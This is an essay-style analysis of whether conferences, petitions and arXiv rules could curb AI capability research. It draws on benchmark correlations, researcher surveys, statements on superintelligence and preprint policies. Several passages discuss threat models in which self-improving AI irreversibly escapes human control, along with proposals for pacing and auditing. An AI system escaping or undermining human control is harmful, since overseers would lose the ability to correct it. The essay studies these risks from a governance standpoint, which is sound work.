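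For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

This would help a reviewer spot authors who abuse an exemption for safety research. If the only evidence for the safety benefit were a higher TruthfulQA score, the reviewer could ask whether the model had simply become more capable. But the correlations describe benchmarks across a few dozen models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show the effect of a particular paper. They also would not help a reviewer assess the optimiser, because its authors never claimed to be working on safety.

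Ren and colleagues also found reason to doubt that norms alone would keep researchers honest. Early work on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later papers moved away from them. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes some questions only to check ordinary comprehension, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety. Nobody enforced these norms, and ignoring them made results look better.

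### Pretraining loss as a common measure

Recent attempts to measure general capability have come from frontier companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a commitment by each company not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

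Loss is a better measure than most benchmarks, which models soon master, and researchers who develop training methods routinely report it, so a reviewer could use it to see how large an improvement was. But Kaplan notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A venue that judged papers by loss alone would miss such work and give researchers an incentive to shift toward it.

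Even a perfect measure would not solve the problem of small contributions. The optimiser paper would report its 0.2% saving accurately, and the saving would still be below any limit a venue could reasonably set.

### Whether safety and capability research can be separated

Many researchers doubt that safety research can be separated from capability research, and their best example is learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and researchers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. This method can make a model do what its users intend, which is one of the main aims of safety research, but it also makes the model more useful and so more worth building.

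Hendrycks and Mazeika were sceptical of calling such work safety research. They argued that users prefer smarter assistants, so training a model on preferences about summaries or computer code can make it more generally capable. Ren and colleagues found some support for this. People's preference for a model's answers correlated strongly with its capability, and some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Defenders reply that a capable model still needs to pursue the right goals in unfamiliar situations, and that this is separate from capability. They may be right, but MT-Bench does not isolate that property. A reviewer of an early paper on human feedback could not have known whether the work would do more to prevent a loss of control or to hasten one.

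Some research can still be separated from gains in general capability. In adversarial training, researchers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that the original method made image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train, so hardly anybody would use it to advance capability. Work on sycophancy is also fairly distinct, since the problem got worse as models became more capable. Reviewers could distinguish papers like these from the optimiser with some confidence, but human feedback would remain disputed, and much of the most influential work may be just as hard to classify.

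Some researchers argue that they must advance capability to study the dangers of strong models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems and can wait for others to build the stronger models. This advice suits an individual who wants to avoid doing harm, but it would not work as a norm for the whole field because it relies on other people continuing to advance capability.

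### Whether a venue can enforce a duty it cannot measure

A venue that punished authors for advancing general capability too far would have to define the limit. Without a way to measure such advances, it would treat similar papers differently, and authors would reasonably see its decisions as arbitrary.

Reviewers already enforce some standards that nobody can measure, such as originality and significance, and the profession tolerates a lot of inconsistency in their judgments. But an author who gets an unlucky score for originality can submit elsewhere with their reputation intact. An accusation of endangering humanity would be more serious and would need better evidence.

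A duty to disclose is easier to enforce than a duty to hold back, because a program chair can check that authors have reported how much compute their method saves without deciding whether the saving is dangerous. Researchers could then add up the reported savings across a year's papers and see the total that no reviewer sees, although they still would not know whom to blame for it.

### Thresholds of scale, gain or purpose

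A venue could avoid judging thousands of small contributions by setting a threshold and examining only the papers above it.

The simplest threshold would be the compute used in a paper's experiments. It would exempt most academic work, and reviewers could apply it to any paper that reported its compute. It would also catch experiments that test whether a promising method keeps improving at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this is when a method's importance becomes clear. But the optimiser would fall below the threshold, because researchers would test it on small models. A fixed threshold would also become less useful every year. If efficiency improves threefold annually, after two years a training run needs only a ninth of the compute to reach the same capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member at the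 evaluator METR who thinks loss is a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Alternatively, a venue could examine only papers that report a large gain, such as a twofold saving in compute. This would catch major advances that are already visible in small experiments. But authors could split an advance across several papers, or make the gain look smaller by comparing their method with a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the comparison matters, with one sequence of ever larger models that improved by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

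Both thresholds restrict publications but leave companies free to use more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that past methods often yielded larger gains as compute grew, and treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will be ineffective without limits on compute. Companies could get more out of methods published years earlier by using more compute.

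A purpose threshold, like the NeurIPS ban on research to make weapons more lethal, requires no measurement. Reviewers only have to read what the authors say they are trying to do, which takes a few minutes. It would work best combined with a threshold of scale. A venue could, for example, send specialists every paper that reports a very large training run and aims to automate AI research. There might be few enough of these papers for the specialists to read each one properly, but they would never see a paper that only proposes a better optimiser.

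## What petitions and surveys show about agreement among researchers

Even if a venue sent its largest and most ambitious projects to specialists, the specialists would still have to agree that some of those projects were wrong to pursue. The best evidence of what machine learning researchers agree on comes from petitions, boycotts and surveys. Hundreds or thousands of researchers have joined protests against particular papers and products, and many believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but few have publicly condemned colleagues for making AI more capable.

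### Protests against particular works and institutions

In 2020 Harrisburg University said its researchers could tell from a photograph of a person's face whether they were a criminal, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. Hao reported in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* that the academic publisher Springer Nature planned to print the paper in a book. The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter against it. VentureBeat counted more than 1,000 signatures, and International Business Times later reported more than 2,200.

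The signers wanted Springer to withdraw the paper, condemn the methods behind it and promise not to publish similar studies. Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, told Vice that nobody could build such a system without racial bias, because the crime data were racist. Springer Nature confirmed that it would not publish the paper, as Predictive Analytics World reported. The letter may not have caused this, since the publisher said that the paper had already failed peer review. Researchers had also condemned a similar paper in 2017, but the Harrisburg team still wrote theirs.

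In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model called GPT-4chan on more than three million threads from a notoriously racist 4chan board. He then had it post more than 30,000 messages there without revealing that they came from a bot. By 5 July, 360 people had signed a statement saying his actions "deserve censure". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research, and employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Meta.

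The signers accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, for instance to detect it, but objected to releasing the bot on people who did not know what it was. They did not ask any publisher or employer to punish Kilcher. They also complained that the AI community had no norms for responsible deployment, and presumably hoped to help create some. Fortune (2022) reported that Hugging Face, which hosted the model for download, had hurriedly imposed a first restriction on access by 7 June. That was early in the controversy, and the petition does not seem to have prompted it.

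Two boycotts in 2018 had very different results. KAIST, a South Korean technical university, had opened a research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh in Sydney, said they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president gave that assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott within days. KAIST valued their cooperation and could meet their demand with a promise, without closing the centre.

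The other boycott was much larger but had less effect. More than 3,000 researchers pledged not to submit to, review for or edit Nature Machine Intelligence, a new journal from the publisher of Nature. They objected to its fees, because machine learning already had good journals that charged neither readers nor authors. It launched in 2019 anyway and became well regarded, since it needed only a small share of the field's authors and could get papers from those who hadn't signed.

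In 2025, moderators of a Reddit debating forum complained that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there to test how persuasive the comments were. Other researchers also criticised the experiment, and the team decided not to publish. As with GPT-4chan, the main offence was deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. The best-known petitions of 2025 and 2026 have been about aims and practices rather than single works.

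### Statements about superintelligence

Researchers have agreed for some time that AI is dangerous. In 2023 many of the field's leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it because it did not blame anyone. That same year, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading company paused.

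The *Statement on Superintelligence* comes closer to condemning the aim. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched it on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They therefore oppose uncontrolled superintelligence in particular, and could accept a controllable one if the public wanted it.

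The signers did not condemn existing models, ordinary research on general capability or anyone who works on either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi read the signers as opposing only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On that reading, an optimiser that saves 0.2% of a model's compute would be far outside the prohibition.

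By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's website showed 134,015 signatures on its superintelligence statement. This total is weak evidence of what machine learning researchers think, because the signers also include Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon, actors and religious leaders. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "experts want to ban it". Some do, but the poll that the institute released with the statement surveyed the American public. In that poll, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

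A petition from inside the companies is better evidence of what the people building AI think. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of frontier companies warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. More than 1,300 people had signed by October, according to Pariser (2026) in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*.

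Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that these signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down, and they wanted the option to exist later. They also did not blame the people doing the work. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race" that no actor was willing to leave on its own. If competition is the cause, each participant can regret the race and still feel entitled to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, which they would hardly have done if it had accused their staff of misconduct.

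In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, written by more than 20 researchers. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, so that years of progress take months or less. The authors include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity.

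The authors warn that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control. They want governments to place auditors inside frontier companies, set safety requirements for continued development and consider a speed limit on capability growth. Olson (2026) reports in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* that they also regard an intelligence explosion as far from certain and list reasons it might not happen, such as shortages of computing power. They address policymakers and do not ask researchers to shun work on automating AI research. Such a request would have been surprising, since two of the authors help lead companies that do this work.

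### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians have been more willing to criticise what AI companies do. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

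The medallists object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is only a means to understanding, and that companies rush to announce solutions without properly explaining the new ideas or citing the work they built on. They worry that this will disrupt the way mathematicians pass on ideas and train students. But they welcome AI that helps people understand mathematics, and they do not ask anyone to stop making models more capable. They use "misalignment" to mean a conflict between the companies' goals and their own, not an AI system that escapes control.

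The declaration shows that a profession can unite quickly against a practice of powerful companies. It helped that most mathematicians do not work for those companies and saw a threat to their own profession. Machine learning researchers would be criticising an industry that employs many of them. Some mathematicians dissented. Tim Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematical understanding has always evolved and that AI will be another stage in that evolution.

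### Why one paper is an easier target

The Harrisburg researchers and Kilcher had few ties to the people who condemned them. Signing either protest took a minute and lost the signer no friends, funding or job prospects. Both targets were also easy to describe, and the victims were easy to imagine.

A petition against research on general capability would target much of the field. An academic who signed it would be condemning co-authors, former students and the companies most likely to hire current students, and might themselves have published a more efficient training method the year before. An OpenAI employee could sign the GPT-4chan statement without trouble at work, but condemning the training of ever more capable models would mean condemning everyone they work with.

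This fear might explain why some people sign anonymously. Of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 (almost a quarter) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), even though the request was mild and two of the main employers supported it. Some may have wanted only to avoid publicity, or may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the letter. But anonymous signatures do less than named ones to establish a norm, because colleagues can't tell who disapproves.

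A narrower petition would be easier to sign. Researchers could, for example, pledge not to help build a superintelligence without a reliable way to control it. In 2018, more than 2,400 people made a similar pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. A pledge commits the signers themselves, whereas a call for government action lets them carry on until the government acts. But the superintelligence pledge would be as easy to evade as a conference rule with the same wording.

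### What researchers say in surveys

People who sign petitions have chosen to speak out, so surveys are a better guide to the rest of the field. The table shows three studies of AI researchers. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and later Katja Grace and colleagues, sent questionnaires to researchers who had published at leading venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted 40- to 60-minute interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

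| Study | Year of survey | Participants | Response rate | Subject closest to the agreement premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 17% | Researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction risk and the speed of AI progress |
| Field and colleagues | 2025 | 25 | 14% | Automated AI research and limits on it |

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. About 35% wanted AI progress to be slower, about 38% wanted it to be faster, and most of the others preferred the current speed. Many respondents therefore thought a catastrophe was possible but did not want the field to slow down.

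Opinion may have changed a lot since 2023, because AI has changed a lot. Pariser found in October 2026 that pacing AI development had become a much more mainstream position inside and outside the AI community. But he was reporting from The Curve, a gathering of a few hundred researchers, executives, activists and politicians in Berkeley, where people who worry about AI were probably overrepresented. Much of the meeting was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Researchers who attend such an event can learn that others share their fears, but the rule prevents them from telling the rest of the profession which respected colleagues do.

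Field and colleagues asked more directly about the work that might lead to superintelligence. Of their 25 participants, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured transparency, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if crossed. They also disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. This scepticism is awkward for conferences because they depend heavily on academics to review papers, and academics may also have the most to lose from a rejection.

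These results come from a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, partly seeking people who had written about AI that improves itself. They recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The 20 participants who saw a severe risk therefore don't show that 80% of the profession does. The split over red lines is more informative, because even people who had thought about the subject and mostly considered it dangerous did not agree on a limit.

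Reviewers who disagree about the remedy will not enforce the same rule, even if many researchers see a danger. The interviews suggest that a conference would find more support for requiring authors to disclose how much of their research AI automated than for rejecting the work.

### Thinking a risk real and thinking work shameful

A researcher can believe that AI might kill everyone and still admire the people who build it. Some researchers expect the benefits to outweigh the risk. Others think a careful company should reach superintelligence before a careless one, or that their own contribution makes no difference. Amodei and Pachocki have both publicly warned about losing control of AI, and both help run companies trying to make it more capable.

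Field and colleagues recruited eight of the 25 researchers they interviewed from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models and AI agents for science. All but five of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the gravest risks, so at least three of the eight must have done so. Researchers in the area can evidently regard its ultimate goal as a grave danger without considering the subject off limits.

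The conferences treat the subject as respectable too. ICLR has hosted a workshop on self-improving models "without human supervision", and ICML 2026 had one on AI with recursive self-improvement. Workshops are a normal way for a field to encourage a new topic. They can also include work on safety, so hosting one does not amount to approving of uncontrolled superintelligence. But a conference that wanted to make research on self-improvement disreputable would be unlikely to host a workshop on it.

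None of the three studies asked researchers whether they would think less of a colleague who worked towards superintelligence. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they asked how respondents felt about researchers working on various military applications, and 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer strongly opposed work on military logistics, so the respondents were not simply against the armed forces. NeurIPS adopted its weapons ban four years later. The organisers were therefore unlikely to face widespread opposition from researchers, though the survey does not show that opinion caused the ban.

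A survey could easily ask a similar question about superintelligence. It could describe a colleague who joins a project to build AI far more capable than people, with no reliable plan for controlling it, and ask whether respondents would still collaborate with that person, recommend them for a job or invite them to give a talk. It could then ask the same about a colleague who develops a more efficient training method. If respondents condemned only the first colleague, their agreement would cover an aim that few researchers admit to, but not the work that might achieve it.

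The survey should also ask respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer, since they might misjudge one another as badly as the landlords did. If most researchers disapproved but thought they were in a minority, publishing the results might change behaviour without any new rule. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had a related aim when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that it would help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. But he meant coordination between companies, and disapproval of individual researchers would need a different kind of common knowledge.

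### Who organises and sponsors the conferences

Even if most researchers disapproved of some work, it would be up to the people who run the conferences to act on that disapproval. Nonprofits own the main conferences. NeurIPS has its own foundation, the International Machine Learning Society runs ICML, and a professional association runs ACL. Volunteers from universities and companies do most of the organising. Of the four program chairs who introduced the NeurIPS checklist in 2021, one worked at Google, one at Microsoft and one at Yahoo. The fourth, Percy Liang of Stanford, helped organise the GPT-4chan statement the following year.

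Technology companies also sponsor the conferences. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have all regularly sponsored NeurIPS, and conferences could attach conditions to such support. Little public evidence suggests that sponsors influence which papers a conference accepts, and companies would have reason to pay for access to thousands of potential recruits even if they had no say over the programme. But a programme chair who proposed condemning research on general capability would need support from colleagues whose employers do that research and help fund the conference.

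Conference leaders have occasionally taken a public position together. The executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 members of its community signed a statement urging policymakers to use existing tools to audit AI systems and resist harmful ones. The leaders of a larger conference could make a similar statement about superintelligence. This was easier for FAccT, though, because the conference exists to study the harms of AI, and its leaders were asking governments to listen to their members rather than telling members that their work was wrong.

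### Whether petitions threaten academic freedom

Critics say petitions punish people for being unpopular. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* compared the letter against Kilcher, a single independent researcher, to a mob with pitchforks. Kilcher complained that he had twice asked one of his critics for a specific example of harm from his bot and received no answer.

The concern is reasonable. A petition measures how many people were willing to sign, and some of them may have read only the headline or followed a famous name. The accused researcher can rarely gather 360 signatures for a reply. Other researchers, especially students and those without permanent jobs, may then avoid a legitimate topic because it looks risky. Such campaigns could also silence people who question popular views, including the view that AI is dangerous.

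Defenders of petitions answer that they are criticism, not censorship, and an ordinary part of scientific debate. They argue that academic freedom protects both a researcher's right to publish an unpopular idea and colleagues' right to call it foolish or wrong, alone or in a group. They add that researchers may choose whom they work with, and that a person who publishes something provocative can't expect others to keep quiet.

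How well this defence works depends on what the signers want. It fits the GPT-4chan statement, whose signers only criticised Kilcher. It also fits the KAIST boycott fairly well, since the researchers withheld only their own cooperation, although they put pressure on a whole university over one centre. The letter to Springer is harder to defend in this way because the signers asked a publisher to refuse future studies. But they also argued that the method was unsound because the data were biased, and publishers are supposed to refuse unsound research.

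Petitioners could not use that argument against most work on general capability, because a training method meant to save compute usually works as claimed. If the researchers asked for a concrete instance of harm, as Kilcher did, the petitioners could offer only a forecast, which would need strong support before it justified damaging anyone's career.

Petitioners can avoid much of the problem by condemning an aim without naming anyone, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* does. Nobody then has to defend their reputation against thousands of strangers, and researchers can dispute the claim openly, as Gowers and Nguyen did with the mathematicians' declaration. But unnamed researchers can assume that the condemnation was meant for someone else.

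## Preprints and social media as routes around peer review

Researchers can post a paper on arXiv, where anyone can read it for free, and announce it on social media, even if a conference rejects it or other researchers disapprove of it. Whether this defeats the premise that researchers cannot bypass peer review depends on how much standing they gain this way compared with having a paper accepted.

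### How arXiv decides what to post

The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1991, when it received about ten papers a month. In October 2026, three months after it left Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit, it received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

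Anyone posting to arXiv in a field for the first time needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that an email address from a university or research institute was enough until 21 January 2026. Endorsers should know the person or look at the paper, but they only have to check that the paper suits the subject area. A doctoral student would normally ask a supervisor.

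Moderators then look at each paper before it appears. They are volunteers with expertise in the subject and make only quick checks, according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. If a paper seems acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. Moderators can move a paper to another category, or decline it because it is plagiarised, unoriginal or of no scholarly interest. They do not referee the experiments or proofs, or send comments to authors.

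arXiv does not require authors or moderators to consider what the work could lead to. Under its closest thing to an ethical rule, arXiv asks authors to think carefully about images that may offend, such as the Lena test image, and may decline a paper whose images are likely to cause egregious offence. It has no comparable rule about a method for building AI that rewrites its own training code.

Posting is also hard to undo. arXiv treats a paper as part of the permanent record once it is posted, and considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. An author who later came to think a method was dangerous could not have the paper removed for that reason.

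### What NeurIPS allows during review

During review, NeurIPS lets authors post preprints under their own names on arXiv, personal websites and social media. They must not state in the public version that it is under review at NeurIPS. The handbook warns that "aggressive advertising" of a submission may break the anonymity rules, but does not define the term.

NeurIPS also formally treats preprints as part of the literature. Reviewers generally may not reject a 2026 submission for being too similar to work that appeared online after 1 March, but similar earlier work counts against it. The same rule applies to preprints and published papers. Authors must cite any paper that influenced them.

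If NeurIPS rejected a paper on a training method on ethical grounds but the preprint stayed online, authors who built on the method would have to cite it in their submissions the next year. The conference would then be enforcing credit for work it had refused to publish.

### Attention before acceptance

The most direct evidence on social media comes from a study of two X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share new machine learning preprints with large audiences. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, first posted as *Tweets to Citations*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared each paper the accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023 with one they did not share. The paired papers came from the same venue and year, covered similar topics, and had similar numbers of authors with similar citation records.

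| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The abstract describes the shared papers as having two to three times as many citations, which slightly overstates AK's ratio of 1.7.

The accounts may just choose better papers. To test this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. But they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, and the accounts might favour something that reviewers don't reward, such as free code or a striking demonstration. Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more cited half, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. When the researchers used the review scores to correct these estimates, the effects were smaller but still clearly positive.

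Randomised trials handle this problem better. Weissburg and colleagues cite two from other fields that, by contrast, found no significant effect of tweets on citations. They argue that machine learning researchers use X much more, which is plausible but untested. AK could test it by choosing at random which of two equally interesting papers to share.

The timing is less open to dispute. The accounts shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv and 95% within a week. If a preprint went up on the day of this year's NeurIPS deadline, any post about it on X from these accounts would typically have come more than four months before the conference's decision.

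Both papers in each pair had the same venue, so the study does not show that attention can replace acceptance. It did not compare popular preprints that every conference rejected with accepted papers that nobody tweeted about.

Newer work documents the growth of preprints more than their effect on careers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 12,520 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. They note that preprints often precede formal publication by months or years. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says arXiv is arguably displacing conferences and journals in AI, and that having a complete paper there can itself confer status.

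The growth could also help the venues. Nobody can skim tens of thousands of papers a month, so readers need some way to choose, and acceptance is one of the few signs that an independent expert has read a paper. The data on AK and Komatsuzaki end in 2023, before most of the growth, so it is unclear whether readers have since come to rely more on conferences or on popular accounts.

### Three papers and what their venues added

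In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI posted *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a language model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The paper gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models. It remained a preprint, with no visible harm to the career of its first author, Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic the following year.

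Researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington developed RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, by training Google's BERT model longer and on more data. ICLR rejected the paper, partly because reviewers saw little novelty in it. Other researchers adopted the model anyway and have cited the preprint many thousands of times. The rejection is still public, but it doesn't seem to have harmed RoBERTa's developers. An ethical objection might have done more lasting damage to their reputations than a complaint about novelty.

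DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model contained a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which Gundlach and colleagues rank as one of the two most important advances in efficiency. DeepMind posted the paper in March, and Google researchers were already discussing it in a paper of their own in April. NeurIPS gave the Chinchilla paper an award that autumn. The award helped the researchers' reputations, but a rejection would have come months too late to keep the rule from other companies.

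All three papers came from well-known laboratories, and people remember them because they succeeded. They show that important work can do without a publication venue, but they are weak evidence of how an ordinary preprint by an unknown author would fare.

### arXiv becomes a gatekeeper

arXiv has become harder to use as a bypass since late 2025, mainly because AI has made papers so easy to write. On 31 October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer scientists must get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that it presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including studies of technology's effects on society, according to The Decoder.

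This makes it harder to use arXiv to discourage work towards uncontrolled superintelligence. An essay arguing that such work is wrong is a position paper, so it needs a venue's approval before it can appear in arXiv's computer science section, while a paper on a more efficient training method can appear there without that approval.

In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it, for example text that cites papers that do not exist. After the ban, some of them must get their papers accepted at a reputable journal or conference before posting them on arXiv, so they cannot use it to bypass peer review. arXiv typically lifts this requirement after three such papers, its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026).

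Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

The limit of two papers a month applies to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. A laboratory with 50 eligible researchers could post 100 papers a month. Few students write more than two papers a month, so the limit hardly restricts them either.

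### Whether arXiv should refuse work on ethical grounds

arXiv reserves the right to decline or remove any content, so it could refuse dangerous research if it chose to. Biology offers a precedent, since the preprint server bioRxiv screens submissions for material that might threaten health or biosecurity. A refusal by arXiv would also have two advantages over a refusal by NeurIPS. It would come before most readers saw the paper, and the authors could not escape it by submitting to ICLR.

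The practical objections are strong, because the moderators already have too much to do. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors takes up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Richardson doubts that arXiv can handle even its ban on invented references, because someone has to judge each case and appeal. Deciding whether a training method brings a loss of control closer is much harder than checking whether a reference exists, and a moderator would have far less time for it than a conference reviewer.

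Authors whose papers arXiv refused could still post them on their own websites. This would be a minor inconvenience for a famous company, but an unknown author might lose most of their readers. Mistaken refusals would therefore do the most harm to the people with the least influence over superintelligence. They would also be hard to correct, because arXiv gives no feedback on appeals and its decisions on them are final.

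Some researchers already think arXiv refuses too much. Avasthi (2026) complains that arXiv's monthly submission limit, which includes rejected submissions, makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have. Avasthi thinks advocates of open science are accidentally building journals. Refusing papers on ethical grounds would make arXiv even more like a journal, and arXiv also serves physicists and mathematicians who have no part in the dispute over AI.

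If a conference refuses a paper on ethical grounds, arXiv would do better to post a notice with the paper than to refuse to host it. arXiv can already record a concern in the comments beside a paper that breaks its policies. It could do the same here if the conference shares its reasons and the authors can reply. A notice would not stop anyone from using the method, but readers would keep access to the paper, and the objection would stay visible if the authors submitted the paper elsewhere.

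### Who can do without a venue

The premise that researchers cannot bypass conference review holds best for students. Accepted papers still count towards doctorates, jobs and visas, and a preprint by an unknown author competes for attention with tens of thousands of others that month. A popular social media account may share it, but no student can plan a career around that. The main alternative for a student whose paper is rejected is to submit it to another conference, and a norm shared by all the leading conferences would remove that option.

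Tenured professors depend less on conference acceptance, because their jobs are safe and people read the preprints of researchers they already know. Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, appeared on 85 of the papers AK shared, more than any other author, although prolific authors would top such a list even if their names made no difference. But professors write most of their papers with students, who need the acceptances. A professor who didn't mind being rejected might still avoid a project that could leave a student without a publication.

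A well-known laboratory needs neither conferences nor arXiv. People read its reports within hours of release, its researchers already have jobs, and it can recruit on the strength of its models. Conferences still have some influence over employees who may want to return to a university, since they would need a publication record to do so. Some companies now release neither a paper nor a preprint about their most valuable methods.

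## The frontier companies' withdrawal from publishing

A conference can refuse only the papers it receives. The reach premise, that the people who would build an uncontrolled superintelligence need conferences, was easy to defend when the companies with the most computing power published their best methods. Those companies still publish a lot of research, but they now reveal much less about how they make their models more capable.

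### From open publication to company secrets

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how universities built on the companies' papers. OpenAI also based the design of its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google published in 2017. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive reacted with a look of disbelief.

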